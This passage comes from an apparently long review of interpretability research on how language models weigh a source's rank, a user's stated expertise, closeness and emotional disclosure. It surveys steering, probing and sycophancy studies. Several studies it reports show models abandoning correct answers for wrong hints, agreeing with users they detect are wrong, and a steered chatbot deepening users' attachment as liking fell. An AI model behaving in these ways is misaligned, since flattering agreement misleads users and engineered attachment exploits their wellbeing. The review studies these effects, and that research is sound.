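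Before that layer, the probabilities in Gemma look much the same with and without a hint, whoever gives it. Then the probability of the physician's suggested answer rises sharply and that of the correct answer collapses. When the hint comes from someone of lower rank, the suggested answer doesn't overtake the correct one. But the logit lens detects an answer only once it is in a form that the output weights can convert into token probabilities, so the earlier layers may already have combined the hint with the physician's rank in some other form.

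### Vectors for one question and for all of them

If models had a general direction for trusting a person more, researchers could extract it and push along it. Joswin and colleagues computed two vectors for each question q, using the activation at the last token of the prompt at the takeover layer:

v_hint(q) = h_physician(q) − h_no hint(q)

v_rank(q) = h_physician(q) − h_first-year(q)

For each question on which the physician's hint had changed the answer, they added that question's own v_hint to the model's activation on the same question without a hint. This reproduced 63 to 82 percent of the changed answers, depending on the model. The average v_hint over all questions reproduced at most 7 percent, no better than a random vector. Similarly, adding a question's own v_rank made a student's or resident's hint almost as damaging as the physician's, while the average v_rank had almost no effect.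 They concluded that the signal depends on the content of each question and that no general "trust more" direction exists.

The high figure is less informative than it looks, because adding v_hint(q) to the activation without a hint gives exactly h_physician(q). The researchers had in effect copied the activation from the physician's version of the prompt, including the hinted letter along with anything about rank. The result shows that by this layer the last token already carries most of what produces the wrong answer.

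The low figure for the average hint vector also has a simple explanation. Suppose an activation had three numbers, one for answering B, one for answering C, and one for the source's rank. A physician who wrongly recommends B instead of C might add (4, −4, 1), and one who wrongly recommends C instead of B might add (−4, 4, 1). The average is (0, 0, 1), which keeps the rank but favors neither answer. When this is added to a prompt without a hint, there is no source whose answer the model could follow.

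The average rank vector is a fairer test, because the researchers added it to prompts in which a student or resident did recommend an answer. Its failure is evidence against a general direction, at least at that layer. The model may already have computed how much weight to give the hint in earlier layers, in which case changing the rank would come too late to affect the answer.

The average changes differ by rank. In Gemma, those caused by the physician's hint and the first-year student's hint had a cosine similarity of 0.57, while similarities between neighboring lower ranks were above 0.93. The difference may be due to rank, or to the physician's hint changing far more answers, so that its average includes more of whatever accompanies a changed answer.

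In their earlier study, Mammen and colleagues did find an averaged vector that worked. They wrote correct answers to about 30 questions per field in the style of a professor and of a high-school student, or the equivalent ranks in medicine and law, without mentioning any titles. From these they built an "expertise" vector that points from the low-ranking style to the high-ranking one. When a physician endorsed a wrong answer, removing this vector from roughly the middle third of the layers brought accuracy back toward its level without an endorsement. Adding the vector made low-ranking endorsers more persuasive. This may have worked where the later experiment failed because it targeted earlier layers. But the study describes no comparison with random vectors, so part of the recovery in accuracy could come from disrupting how the models process the endorsement.

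A credibility direction may also exist for other kinds of source. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) studied models that process both text and images, and looked at how far a news outlet's reputation outweighs the content of its article. Steering reduced this effect by 41 percent, but an instruction in the prompt reduced it more.

### Did the hint erase the correct answer?

Joswin and colleagues describe the takeover as erasure of the correct answer. They trained probes to read the correct letter from Gemma's activations on questions without hints, then applied the probes to questions with the physician's hint. Where the hint had changed Gemma's answer, the probes' accuracy dropped from above 0.9 to about 0.05, well below the 0.25 expected from guessing. Where Gemma had resisted the hint, the probes remained accurate. Linear probes and small neural networks gave the same result, so the researchers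 inferred that the correct answer was gone rather than moved.

A probe trained this way may detect the letter the model is about to output rather than the correct letter, since the two are the same whenever the model answers correctly. Such a probe would pick the hinted letter whenever the hint succeeded and the correct letter whenever it failed, which matches the results. Neither kind of probe was trained on activations from prompts with hints, so neither could have learned to find the correct answer in a form that appears only in those prompts.

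The missing experiment is to train a new probe on the questions whose answers changed. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) ran this test on a different kind of error, in which a model gives the wrong one of about 50 candidate values. A probe trained on these errors found the right value in the final layer 73.9 percent of the time, versus about 2 percent for guessing. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) also recovered correct answers behind wrong outputs, but cautioned that a probe might do the arithmetic itself from the numbers in the question. This matters less for the licensing exam, because a small probe could hardly work out a medical diagnosis on its own.

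Even if the new probe also failed, the model could still represent the answer. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites an experiment by Nadaf on vectors that represent a task. In 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, such a vector steered the output even though two versions of the logit lens and a two-layer probe failed to read the answer.

The models' written reasoning also shows that some knowledge survives the hint. One of Joswin and colleagues' examples is a question about the urine of a diabetic man who has gone three days without insulin. Gemma reasoned correctly, with or without the physician's hint, that the bicarbonate would be low, but with the hint it chose an option in which bicarbonate was high. In another example, however, Qwen changed the medical facts to fit the hint, attributing a caramel-like odor to the wrong metabolic disease.

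*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) examines attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, in 12 open-weight models, including the three in the medical experiment. In every model, many of the heads that distinguish false statements from true ones also distinguish a user's wrong answers from right ones. This suggests that models can detect an error while agreeing with it. Pandey did not vary anyone's rank, and a signal that a claim is wrong may not include the right answer. Still, the results suggest that the physician's hint more likely overrides the correct answer than deletes it.

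### When the user claims the expertise

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven models of about 7 billion parameters on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects. Before each question, the user stated a belief in a wrong answer. In some versions, she first described her skill level as beginner, intermediate or expert.

When users simply stated a belief, the models chose the user's wrong answer 63.7 percent of the time on average. The researchers report that the user's level of expertise changed this rate by no more than 4.4 percentage points in any model. The tables in the longer version, *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), show a somewhat larger spread, up to 7.2 points for Pythia, but the effect is still small. Llama-3.1-8B agreed with self-described experts slightly less often than with beginners.

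Wang and colleagues also concluded that the models do not encode the user's expertise. They applied principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the data vary most, to activations from a late layer. In Llama, the average positions of the three expertise levels had cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.997 with one another. The bare belief pointed in nearly the opposite direction, with similarities of −0.96 to −0.998 to the expertise levels.

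Those numbers cannot support the conclusion, because the method first subtracts the average of all the data. Suppose the bare belief lies at 10 on a single axis and the three expertise levels lie at 2, 1 and −1. The average is 3, and subtracting it gives 7, −1, −2 and −4. The three levels now have a cosine similarity of 1 with one another and −1 with the bare belief, even though they still differ along the axis. The bare belief also lacks a self-description, so its distance from the others may reflect the form of the prompt. Expertise could also lie along a direction that the analysis discards because the data vary too little along it.

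Another study, *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), did find a direction for the user's expertise. It built a steering vector that points from statements such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic" to statements such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years," then scored new contexts by how far they lay along that vector. It reports causal evidence from steering that a higher score means the model treats the user as more competent. This kind of direction describes only the user, so it does not show that a model compares the user's expertise with its own.

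Wang and colleagues' final experiment changed the grammatical person. When they replaced "I believe" with a report of what someone else believed, agreement fell by an average of 13.6 points. The longer version's tables also contain a pattern that the researchers do not discuss. These are the rates of agreement, in percent, for the four models trained to follow instructions:

| Model | User is a beginner | User is an expert | Third person is a beginner | Third person is an expert |
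|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.7 | 45.8 | 23.9 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.0 | 39.5 | 23.5 | 34.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.6 | 61.9 | 39.5 | 45.5 |
| OLMoE | 77.9 | 77.8 | 51.4 | 60.6 |

Expertise made all four models 6 to 11 points more likely to agree with a third person, but did not make any of them more likely to agree with the user. The other three models, which lack this training, showed no consistent increase in agreement with either.

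The two studies can be partly reconciled because Joswin and colleagues attributed every hint to a third person, the condition in which Wang and colleagues found an effect of expertise. Joswin and colleagues suggest that models discount first-person claims because any user can make them. If so, the models discount only the credential, since they agree with a self-described beginner roughly 1.5 to 2 times as often as with a beginner described in the third person.

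The speaker cannot explain the whole difference, because a rise of 11 points is far smaller than the physician's effect. The tasks also differed. Joswin and colleagues used recognized medical ranks on medical questions, while Wang and colleagues used generated descriptions, some as awkward as "As a Capable in Econometrics." Joswin and colleagues also say these descriptions often didn't match the question's field, but this is uncertain because the recipe in the longer version inserts "the MMLU subject", which could mean the subject of the question itself.

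The order of the prompt may also matter. Wang and colleagues put the opinion before the question, while Joswin and colleagues put the hint after it, close to where the model answers. Neither study varied the order alone, so its contribution to the gap is still unknown. The scoring also differed, since Wang and colleagues counted every question and Joswin and colleagues counted only those the model had first answered correctly. In both studies, the change happens at a similar depth in Llama-3.1-8B, with the user's opinion becoming dominant at about layer 19 and the physician's hint at layer 17.

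Later work also distinguishes sources from users. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) tested linear directions by adding and removing them in five families of open-weight models with 20 to 32 billion parameters. It concluded that deference to a source and agreement with a user are not interchangeable. A direction learned from quoted physicians may therefore poorly predict how a model treats a user who says she is a physician.

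### Friends, experts and junior models

In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four models yes-or-no questions and told them that up to nine experts, friends or other language models had all given the same answer. On a reading-comprehension test, the models followed nine wrong experts in 36.5 percent of cases and nine wrong language models in 16 percent. Friends had about the same influence as language models. The models got 10 to 12 percent of these questions wrong without any such information, so nine friends changed few answers.

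In a second experiment, one human source and one language model source disagreed. When this led a tested model to change its answer on the reading test, it moved toward the human's answer 91 percent of the time if the human was described as an expert, but only 40 percent of the time if the human was described as a friend. This shows that calling a source a friend adds little credibility, but it does not test whether a model defers to someone close to it, because the friends were the user's.

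Barkett (2026), in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, paired two copies of GPT-4.1-nano and gave both a status, introducing one as a "senior expert and team leader" and the other as a "junior trainee." The copies rated the sentiment of film reviews, received each other's ratings, and could then revise their own. The junior copy moved toward its partner's rating in 59 percent of trials, and the senior copy did so in 24 percent.

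He then paired GPT-4.1-nano with GPT-3.5-turbo, an older and weaker model. The weaker model deferred in about 78 percent of trials whether or not it was labeled senior. The stronger model deferred in 37 percent of trials when it was labeled senior and in about 75 percent when the weaker model was.

This experiment comes closer than the others to testing relative status, but it always paired a junior model with a senior one. The junior model might have deferred because of its own label alone rather than the difference in rank. Pairing juniors with juniors and seniors with seniors would separate these explanations, as the matched roles do in the four-row table of the first section. Barkett also measured only behavior, so his results don't show whether either model computed the difference in rank.

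### When deference is justified

A model that follows a physician's advice on a medical question may be doing the right thing. The hint in Joswin and colleagues' experiment was always wrong, but the model had no way to detect that. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that researchers should judge a change of answer by the evidence available at the time, and propose Bayes' rule as an ideal standard.

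For a question with four options, suppose a source is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. If the source recommends B, the probability of B should become

P(B | hint) = P(B)·r / [P(B)·r + (1 − P(B))·(1 − r)/3]

Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.7 and each other option 0.1. If a physician who is right 90 percent of the time answers B, the model should raise its probability for B from 0.1 to 0.75 and switch. If a student who is right 40 percent of the time answers B, the model should raise it only to 0.18 and stay with A. In this example, the model should switch exactly when the source is right more than 70 percent of the time, a threshold equal to the model's initial confidence in A.

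The three models in the medical experiment answered roughly 60 percent of questions correctly without hints. A board-certified physician could easily do better, so a model that often switched to the physician's answer might improve its accuracy in ordinary use. An accuracy of 15 percent under wrong hints shows that the models give the physician's answer a lot of weight. To show that they give it too much weight, researchers would also need to know how confident each model was and how reliable the physician should be.

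Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, measured the models' confidence. They asked seven models each question up to 100 times and calculated the entropy of the answers:

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is the share of samples that gave answer a. H is 0 if every sample gives the same answer and 1 if the samples split evenly between two answers. The researchers then proposed a new wrong option and counted how often the model switched to it. On economics questions, the models switched in 10.1 percent of cases on average when H was 0 and in 37.6 percent when H was above 0. Guo and colleagues classify only the switches at H = 0 as pure sycophancy. Even these could include sensible changes, since a model can give the same wrong answer 100 times.

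They also attributed the new option to a panel of senior economists. They describe this as a test of the user's expertise, but the panel is again a third party. The attribution made Mistral and Qwen models switch more often even when H was 0. In GPT-5.4, it mainly changed how switching rose with uncertainty, which is closer to following Bayes' rule.

Shapira and colleagues varied the reliability of the source directly. They gave two GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 questions that each model could answer correctly, together with a claim that supported a plausible wrong answer. Some prompts stated how often the source had been right, and the models followed the claim more often when that rate was higher. They also followed apparently credible outside sources more often than the user, and usually sided with the source when the two recommended different wrong answers. A model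 that weighs evidence should follow more credible sources more often, but these results do not show that the models give the evidence the right weight.

*BASIL* (2025) measures that distinction. It records how far a user's stated belief moves a model's probabilities and, separately, whether the move increases the model's error relative to Bayes' rule. Another way to isolate excess deference is to remove the evidence and keep the social pressure. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) includes prompts in which a professor only hopes that an answer is right. Her hope is not evidence that it is, so a model that moved toward the answer would be responding to something other than her knowledge.

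Comparing users with third parties gives further evidence that models defer too much to users. Shapira and colleagues found that models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party. Wang and colleagues' tables show a larger gap in small models. Llama agreed with a self-described beginner 48.7 percent of the time and with a beginner described in the third person 23.9 percent of the time. Neither had any claim to expertise, so the difference of about 25 points is hard to justify as a response to evidence.

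One possible explanation is that models seek the user's approval. Shapira and colleagues tested this by telling the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false belief had about the same effect in both cases. This is evidence against the models adjusting their answers to who will see them, but training could have left them with a habit of agreeing with users even when the user won't see the answer. The researchers also told the models in both cases that only correctness would affect their score, which may have reduced any difference.

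Reducing deference can also make a model worse at accepting corrections. Shapira and colleagues compared how often models adopted claims from users and from reliable sources. Half of the claims were correct and would have fixed a mistake. Opus 5 adopted the user's claim in 21 percent of cases and Sonnet 5 in 78 percent, which makes Opus 5 look much less sycophantic. But Opus 5 also adopted only 27 percent of the claims from reliable sources, compared with 98 percent for Sonnet 5.

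The researchers found the same trade-off inside two small open-weight models. They set to zero the 1,000 weights that contributed most to agreement with users' unsupported claims, sparing any that mattered for ordinary answers. The models then agreed with users less often and performed about as well as before on general benchmarks. But they also accepted corrections from experts, reference works and tools less often, although the researchers had not used such corrections to choose the weights. When the researchers repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the selected weights were the same.

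## Closeness and distance

Researchers who report that a language model handles closeness may mean that it recognizes how close two other people are, that it writes as a close friend or a stranger would, or that it tracks how close the current user is to it. Only tracking would involve a relationship variable, because only then is the model one of the two parties. There is good evidence that models can recognize closeness between other people and adjust how they write, but the evidence that they track their closeness to the user is thin and indirect.

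### Recognizing closeness between other people

In *Are they lovers or friends?*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) gave nine models about 1,100 dialogues from English and Korean film scripts and asked what relationship the speakers had. The models scored about 75 to 80 percent in English and 58 to 69 percent in Korean. In 10 to 25 percent of their answers, they named a relationship that was unlikely given the dialogue, and these answers made up a good share of the errors. Letting models reason before answering helped little and sometimes amplified social biases. A lack of cues probably doesn't explain the lower Korean scores, since Korean verb endings mark formality much as *tu* and *vous* do in French.

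The type of relationship is only a rough guide to closeness. *The Shape of Power* (2026), a scheme for labeling dialogues in several languages, separately records whether two speakers are familiar with each other, what kind of relationship they have, and whether their goals align. Its "social" category includes both friends and enemies, and enemies may know each other very well.

Language models also capture differences in how socially close and distant people talk, and *HumT DumT* (2025) uses these differences to score text. It compares how likely speakers at different social distances are to have said a given sentence. The score describes the text and does not involve the model's activations.

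But all of these tests involve relationships that the model is not part of, so they cannot show whether it represents its own relationship with the user.

### A steering vector for seeking relationships

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, built a way to adjust how strongly a chatbot seeks a relationship with its user, then tested it on 3,534 people. They treated relationship-seeking as a stance the chatbot takes, made up of two kinds of behavior. The first was acting like a human, such as by using humor, simulating emotion and claiming lived experience. The second was building a relationship, such as by gradually disclosing things about itself and showing investment in the user.

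The researchers had language models write conversations in which one reply sought a relationship and another avoided it, which gave them about 16,000 pairs. They did not subtract average activations, as in the usual recipe. They trained a steering vector v by its effect on the output, adjusting it to lower this loss:

loss = −log σ( dβ [ log(P_v(seek) / P_0(seek)) − log(P_v(avoid) / P_0(avoid)) ] )

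P_0 is the probability that the unsteered model gives to a reply, P_v is the probability after adding d·v to the activations at one layer, and β is 0.1. If adding v doubles the probability of the seeking reply and halves the probability of the avoiding reply, the bracket is log 4, or about 1.39, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.63. In training, d is randomly +1 or −1. When d is −1, subtracting v has to make the avoiding reply more likely, so the finished vector works in both directions.

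The researchers trained 32 candidate steering vectors in two sizes of Llama 3.1 and chose one for layer 31 of the 70-billion-parameter version. The strength of the steering is λ, and λ = 0 leaves the model unchanged. For λ between −1 and 1, most benchmark scores stayed within 2 to 5 percent of the unsteered model's. Sycophancy was an exception, rising from 36.9 percent at λ = −1.5 to 88.6 percent at λ = 1.5.

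A prompt can also make a chatbot friendlier, but users can override it. When simulated users asked partway through a conversation for the model to act differently, such as like a close friend or a tool, prompted models shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking. The steered Llama shifted by less than 0.25 points, even at λ = ±1.5.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to the steered Llama for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered follow-up questions roughly a month later. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five steering strengths (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), to emotional or political topics, and to a chatbot with or without summaries of earlier conversations. The table compares the positive strengths with the negative ones in the four-week trial, in points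 on scales from 0 to 100.

| Participants' rating | Effect of relationship-seeking | Over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | Advantage fell from 11 to 4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | Stable |
| Sad that the week's conversations are over | +6.0 | Rose, faster with higher λ |
| Feels connected and understood | +10.3 | Fell, faster with higher λ |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 | No significant trend |
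| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Compared before and after only |

Engagement, attachment, the sense of friendship and the wish for future companionship all peaked when relationship-seeking was set to λ = 0.5, and were lower at λ = 1. The researchers also scored 100 models from 2023 to 2025 for relationship-seeking, and the median 2025 model matched the steered Llama at λ = 0.28.

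Participants gradually liked the relationship-seeking versions less, yet grew sadder when the week's conversations ended. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the way "wanting" separates from "liking" in addiction. Twenty-three percent of individual participants showed this pattern. They estimate that one more person would show it for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. But the sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so some of the increase may reflect that loss rather than steadily growing attachment.

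At the end of the trial, 44 percent of participants chose to spend extra, unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot. The odds of doing so were twice as high as after a single session, though the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two trials. Relationship-seeking briefly improved people's mood after a conversation but had no discernible effect on their emotional or social health over the month.

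### A single neuron for distance

Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, tried to control distance by changing one neuron in the small model Qwen3.5-4B. They wanted a "distant crush", a character who is guarded and only sometimes warm. They first tried four neurons from a public catalogue, but none produced this manner. One, called "Partner", only inserted words like "partner" into the replies.

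They then wrote a guarded and an eager reply to each of eight messages. When someone asks to meet again soon, for example, the guarded reply is that next week might be possible, and the eager one suggests tomorrow. They ran the 16 replies through the model and ranked every neuron by the size of

q = (‖w‖ / m) · mean(a_guarded − a_eager)

Here a is the neuron's activation averaged over a reply, w is the direction the neuron adds to the residual stream, and m is the typical length of the residual stream at that layer. They found neuron 7515 in layer 9 through this search. To steer with a dose of 0.3, they raised the neuron's activation until the length of what it added was 30 percent of m.

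As a control, they steered random neurons in the same layer with the same strength. Three language models rated the replies to nine new messages on a scale from 1 (fully available) to 5 (holding back). The raters were not told which replies were steered. The table gives the average ratings, with the range across three random neurons for the control.

| Condition | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
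| No steering | 1.17 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Random neurons, dose 0.3 | 1.50–1.83 | 1.29–2.00 | 1.17–1.71 |
| Neuron 7515, dose 0.3 | 2.92 | 2.96 | 2.58 |
| Neuron 7515, dose 0.4 | 3.21 | 3.29 | 3.08 |

Neuron 7515 clearly had a larger effect than the random neurons. But by rater B's scores, one random neuron raised distance nearly half as much, so some of neuron 7515's effect may come from general disruption.

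The researchers also switched the dose between +0.3 and −0.3 during short conversations. The raters judged that the replies moved in the planned direction at 18 to 21 of 24 switches, compared with 7 to 9 for a random neuron. Negative doses made the character only slightly less distant than without steering, probably because it was already eager and had little room to become warmer.

Steering the character toward distance made some of its answers worse. One of the nine messages asked for 9 times 6. The unsteered character answered correctly in all three trials, but at a dose of 0.3 it was correct in only one. In some trials the steered character replied "Who cares about math". Steering also lowered coherence ratings from about 4.9 to between 4.2 and 4.6.

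This is a small, exploratory study. Each average in the table comes from 27 replies, all by one character in one model, and the researchers chose the neuron and the dose based on earlier trials. A human reviewer agreed with the direction of the effect but found many pairs of replies about equally distant. On ordinary assistant tasks without the character, a dose of 0.3 lowered the warmth rating only from 3.28 to 3.06. The neuron's effect therefore seems to depend on the role and may not carry over to an ordinary assistant.

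### Sparse features for agreeableness and warmth

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which is one reason researchers use sparse autoencoders. In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) looked for sparse features of personality in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained further for reasoning. For each of five traits, they generated 500 pairs of sentences describing opposite reactions to the same situation. In one example from their earlier paper, *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), someone needs reassurance after a break-up, and the speaker either offers warm support or focuses on practical realities.

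One feature in layer 9 was active on 202 of the 500 agreeable sentences and 45 of the 500 disagreeable ones. After the researchers reworded every sentence, the counts were 224 and 64, so the feature does not depend on particular words. They then used the feature to steer the model while it gave advice about everyday situations. The model chose an agreeable option in 70.5% of its answers without steering, 78.5% with positive steering and 62.8% with negative steering.

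An ordinary steering vector had a larger effect on agreeableness, moving the share to 0.807 and 0.422. Zhang and colleagues favor sparse features because ordinary steering vectors can make a model's answers unusable. That happened with neuroticism, where only 14 to 28 percent of answers were usable, but with agreeableness about 99 percent were.

Steering the model toward agreeableness instead of away from it improved its results on tests of anger management and ethical competence, but lowered them on several tasks that call for acting on one's own behalf. An assistant steered this way might therefore be better at handling a quarrel but worse at defending an unwelcome view.

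The personality inventory that Zhang and colleagues used lists warmth under extraversion rather than agreeableness, together with traits such as assertiveness and excitement-seeking. Their extraversion feature also steered the model in both directions, but it mixes warmth with those other traits, so neither it nor the agreeableness feature isolates warmth. Both features also describe the speaker, not how close the speaker is to the other person. In the break-up example, the person who needs comfort could be an old friend or someone the speaker has just met.

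### Why controlling manner does not reveal an estimate

If a model tracked closeness, the user's messages would change its estimate of closeness, the estimate would change its stance, and the stance would change its reply. Steering the stance changes the reply whether or not the model has such an estimate, so it doesn't show that the model tracks closeness. A model without an estimate could take its stance from its training, the system prompt or the tone of the last message.

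The way Kirk and colleagues made their vector adds to the problem. They trained it to make certain replies more likely. Any direction with that effect would have met that goal, so the vector doesn't necessarily match anything the model computes without steering.

Their trial also shows that users can easily mistake a chatbot's manner for familiarity with them. Some participants had a chatbot with no memory of earlier sessions, so it could not have carried an estimate of closeness from one day to the next. These participants still rated the relationship-seeking versions as more personalized, by 13.2 points out of 100.

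In Chawla and Dhiman's final experiments, the system prompt always described the character as texting a friend. The neuron made the character colder while the stated relationship stayed the same, as happens when a friend is in a bad mood. The researchers could have asked the steered model how well the two people knew each other. If the answer had stayed the same while the replies grew colder, this would have shown that stance can change without a change in closeness.

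A feature can also respond strongly to a property of the text without affecting the reply. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, Zhang and colleagues describe a feature that was active on 88.4 percent of the sentences at one pole of conscientiousness and 9.6 percent at the other. Steering the model with this feature hardly changed what it wrote, even at strongly negative and strongly positive settings. A search that keeps only features with visible effects on replies could therefore discard one that tracks closeness.

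### What a shared history changes

If models tracked closeness, a longer shared history should change how they behave. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested this with real conversations. Thirty-eight students used a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks, making 90 requests each on average. The researchers then gave five models from 2025 ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum whose readers thought the user had behaved badly. Each conflict ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" They counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest the user had done anything wrong.

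The models answered with no history, with a student's full conversations, or with a memory profile, which is a summary of the student based on those conversations. The last two columns give changes in percentage points from the first.

| Model | No history | Full conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
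| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

A memory profile raised Gemini's rate from 30 to roughly 75 percent, but this is weak evidence of closeness. The prompt with the profile also included an instruction to personalize the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the history. Giving the model the same instruction with an empty profile would help separate their effects. The profile also records less of the relationship than the full conversations, yet it had a much larger effect in three models.

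The researchers also tested histories of unrelated conversations with no personal details, matched in length to the students' own. These raised the rate by 5 points in GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. Compared with these, the students' real histories changed the rate by −1, 3 and 10 points. So in GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini, most of the effect of a real history could come from having any long text in the prompt. Llama's 10 points are harder to interpret, because some histories made it write nonsense. The researchers excluded 38 percent of the real histories and 55 percent of the unrelated ones for this reason.

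Every model except GPT-4.1 Mini also received a history of conversations it had not taken part in. Two weeks of asking a chatbot about coursework and recipes may not have made any of the students close to it anyway, and Jain and colleagues did not vary how close the students were to it.

A model's manner can also change within one conversation. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) had a simulated user hold 960 five-turn conversations with each of four models from 2024. Human-like behaviors, including empathy and validation, were most frequent when the user was looking for friendship. For most of these behaviors, the first instance came after the opening turn more than half the time.

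Chance alone could produce that pattern, even though it looks like growing closeness. If a behavior had a 0.2 probability of appearing in each turn, regardless of earlier turns, it would appear at least once in 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67 percent of five-turn conversations. It would first appear in the opening turn in 20 percent of all conversations and in a later turn in 47 percent. About 70 percent of first appearances would therefore come after the opening turn, without any change in the relationship.

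Ibrahim and colleagues also found that human-like turns were more likely after an earlier one. This may be because a model continues in the manner it has started, or because some topics lead to such behavior throughout a conversation. Topic could also explain the friendship result, since users looking for a friend bring up different subjects from users planning a trip.

Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *No Matter Who You Are*, come closest to asking whether it makes a difference whom a model is talking to. They searched for sparse features that indicate a text is addressed to someone, using two models of 8 and 9 billion parameters, each before and after assistant training. They found the features by contrasting prompts, such as the same text with an instruction either to respond to what the user says or to continue the text. In the assistant-trained version of Gemma 2, strengthening the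 feature from such contrasts raised a score for validating users in moral conflicts from 0.50 to 0.81, and strengthening the opposite feature lowered it to 0.41. The versions without assistant training did not respond in this way.

Sun and colleagues then trained a model with the name "John" in place of the usual "user" label. The model was about as sycophantic toward people with names that had not appeared in training as it was toward John. They conclude that agreement depends on whether there is an addressee, not on who the addressee is.

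The names did not come with any relationship, so the experiment does not show that closeness has no effect. It does suggest another explanation for apparent effects of closeness. A user who writes "you are my closest friend" is addressing the model more directly than one who asks for a recipe, and the model might become more agreeable for that reason alone.

### The experiment that is missing

Researchers have extracted vectors for emotions and personality traits, but as of December 2026 no published study appears to have trained a probe for how close a user is to the assistant. The nearest results come from Holmov and colleagues, who found directions for friendly and trusting users. These directions describe the user rather than the relationship, and they were hard to tell apart from the model's estimate that the user means well.

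Researchers could build such a probe from minimal pairs, which are prompts that differ only in the property of interest. For example, a user might write "You are closer to me than my sister is" or "My sister is closer to me than you are." The two sentences contain the same words, so a classifier that counts single words cannot distinguish them. The rest of the conversation would be identical, and the researchers would read the activations at the final question.

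A classifier that counts word pairs could still separate these sentences, and both describe only the user's feelings. A stronger design would make closeness depend on both the user and the assistant's character. The system prompt would describe the character as an old friend of Ana's who has never met Ben, or the reverse, and the user would introduce themselves as Ana or Ben.

| User | Assistant's character is an old friend of | Closeness |
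|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ana | Close |
| Ana | Ben | Strangers |
| Ben | Ana | Strangers |
| Ben | Ben | Close |

A classifier based on word counts would do no better than guessing. As with the shared role in the first section, a linear probe could succeed only if the model had already combined the two facts.

The model might only represent that the same name fills both slots. To rule this out, the researchers would need to show that a closeness probe does not respond to matching prompts about something other than closeness, such as which of the two has paid an invoice.

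The method for finding the direction already exists. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) took the activation at the last token for both members of each pair, in that case appropriate and inappropriate ways of sharing information. It centered the differences between them on their average, looked for the direction along which they varied most, and trained a separate linear probe at each layer. If every pair is subtracted in the same order, centering removes the shift the researcher wants to find. For example, the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1) become (0, 1) and (0, −1), losing the 3 they share. For closeness, the plain average of the differences would be safer.

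The experiment would also have to separate closeness from stance. Half of the prompts in each row could tell the character to be curt and the other half to be warm. A closeness probe's score should not depend on that instruction, so a curt old friend should still score high. Researchers could also apply Kirk and colleagues' vector and check whether the probe's output rises with λ. If it did, the probe would probably be measuring manner.

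Success with Ana and Ben would show only that a model tracks closeness between characters when it speaks for one of them. The probe would then have to work on long, real conversations without assigned roles, and human raters would have to judge how close each user had become to the assistant. Probes for user attributes lost much of their accuracy in this step. The close and distant conversations should also come from similar users, since Pei and Jurgens found that gender norms, as well as social distance, shape how intimate people's language is.

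Finally, the researchers would remove the direction and leave the history in place. If the model uses an estimate of closeness, the woman who called it her closest friend should get a different answer about her restaurant, and removing a random direction should not have the same effect.

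## Emotional disclosure

Disclosure is easier to study than closeness because researchers can add a confession of loneliness to a prompt or leave it out. Finding out what a model does with the confession is harder. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) borrows a distinction from psychology between cognitive empathy, which is recognizing what someone feels, and affective empathy, which is responding in a way that suits the feeling. People can have one without the other. In a language model, the recognition would be part of the user model, and the response would be part of the model's stance. Both could occur without changing what the model tells the user about her plans.

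There is good evidence that language models can recognize emotional content at a basic level. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) tested whether models respond to emotional meaning or only to emotion words, using passages that convey a feeling only by describing a situation. Even models with 1 billion parameters detected the emotional significance of these passages almost perfectly, but identifying the specific emotion was harder. The result shows that the models don't need words like "grief", though they may still rely on other words associated with emotion, such as "funeral".

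### How Anthropic built its emotion vectors

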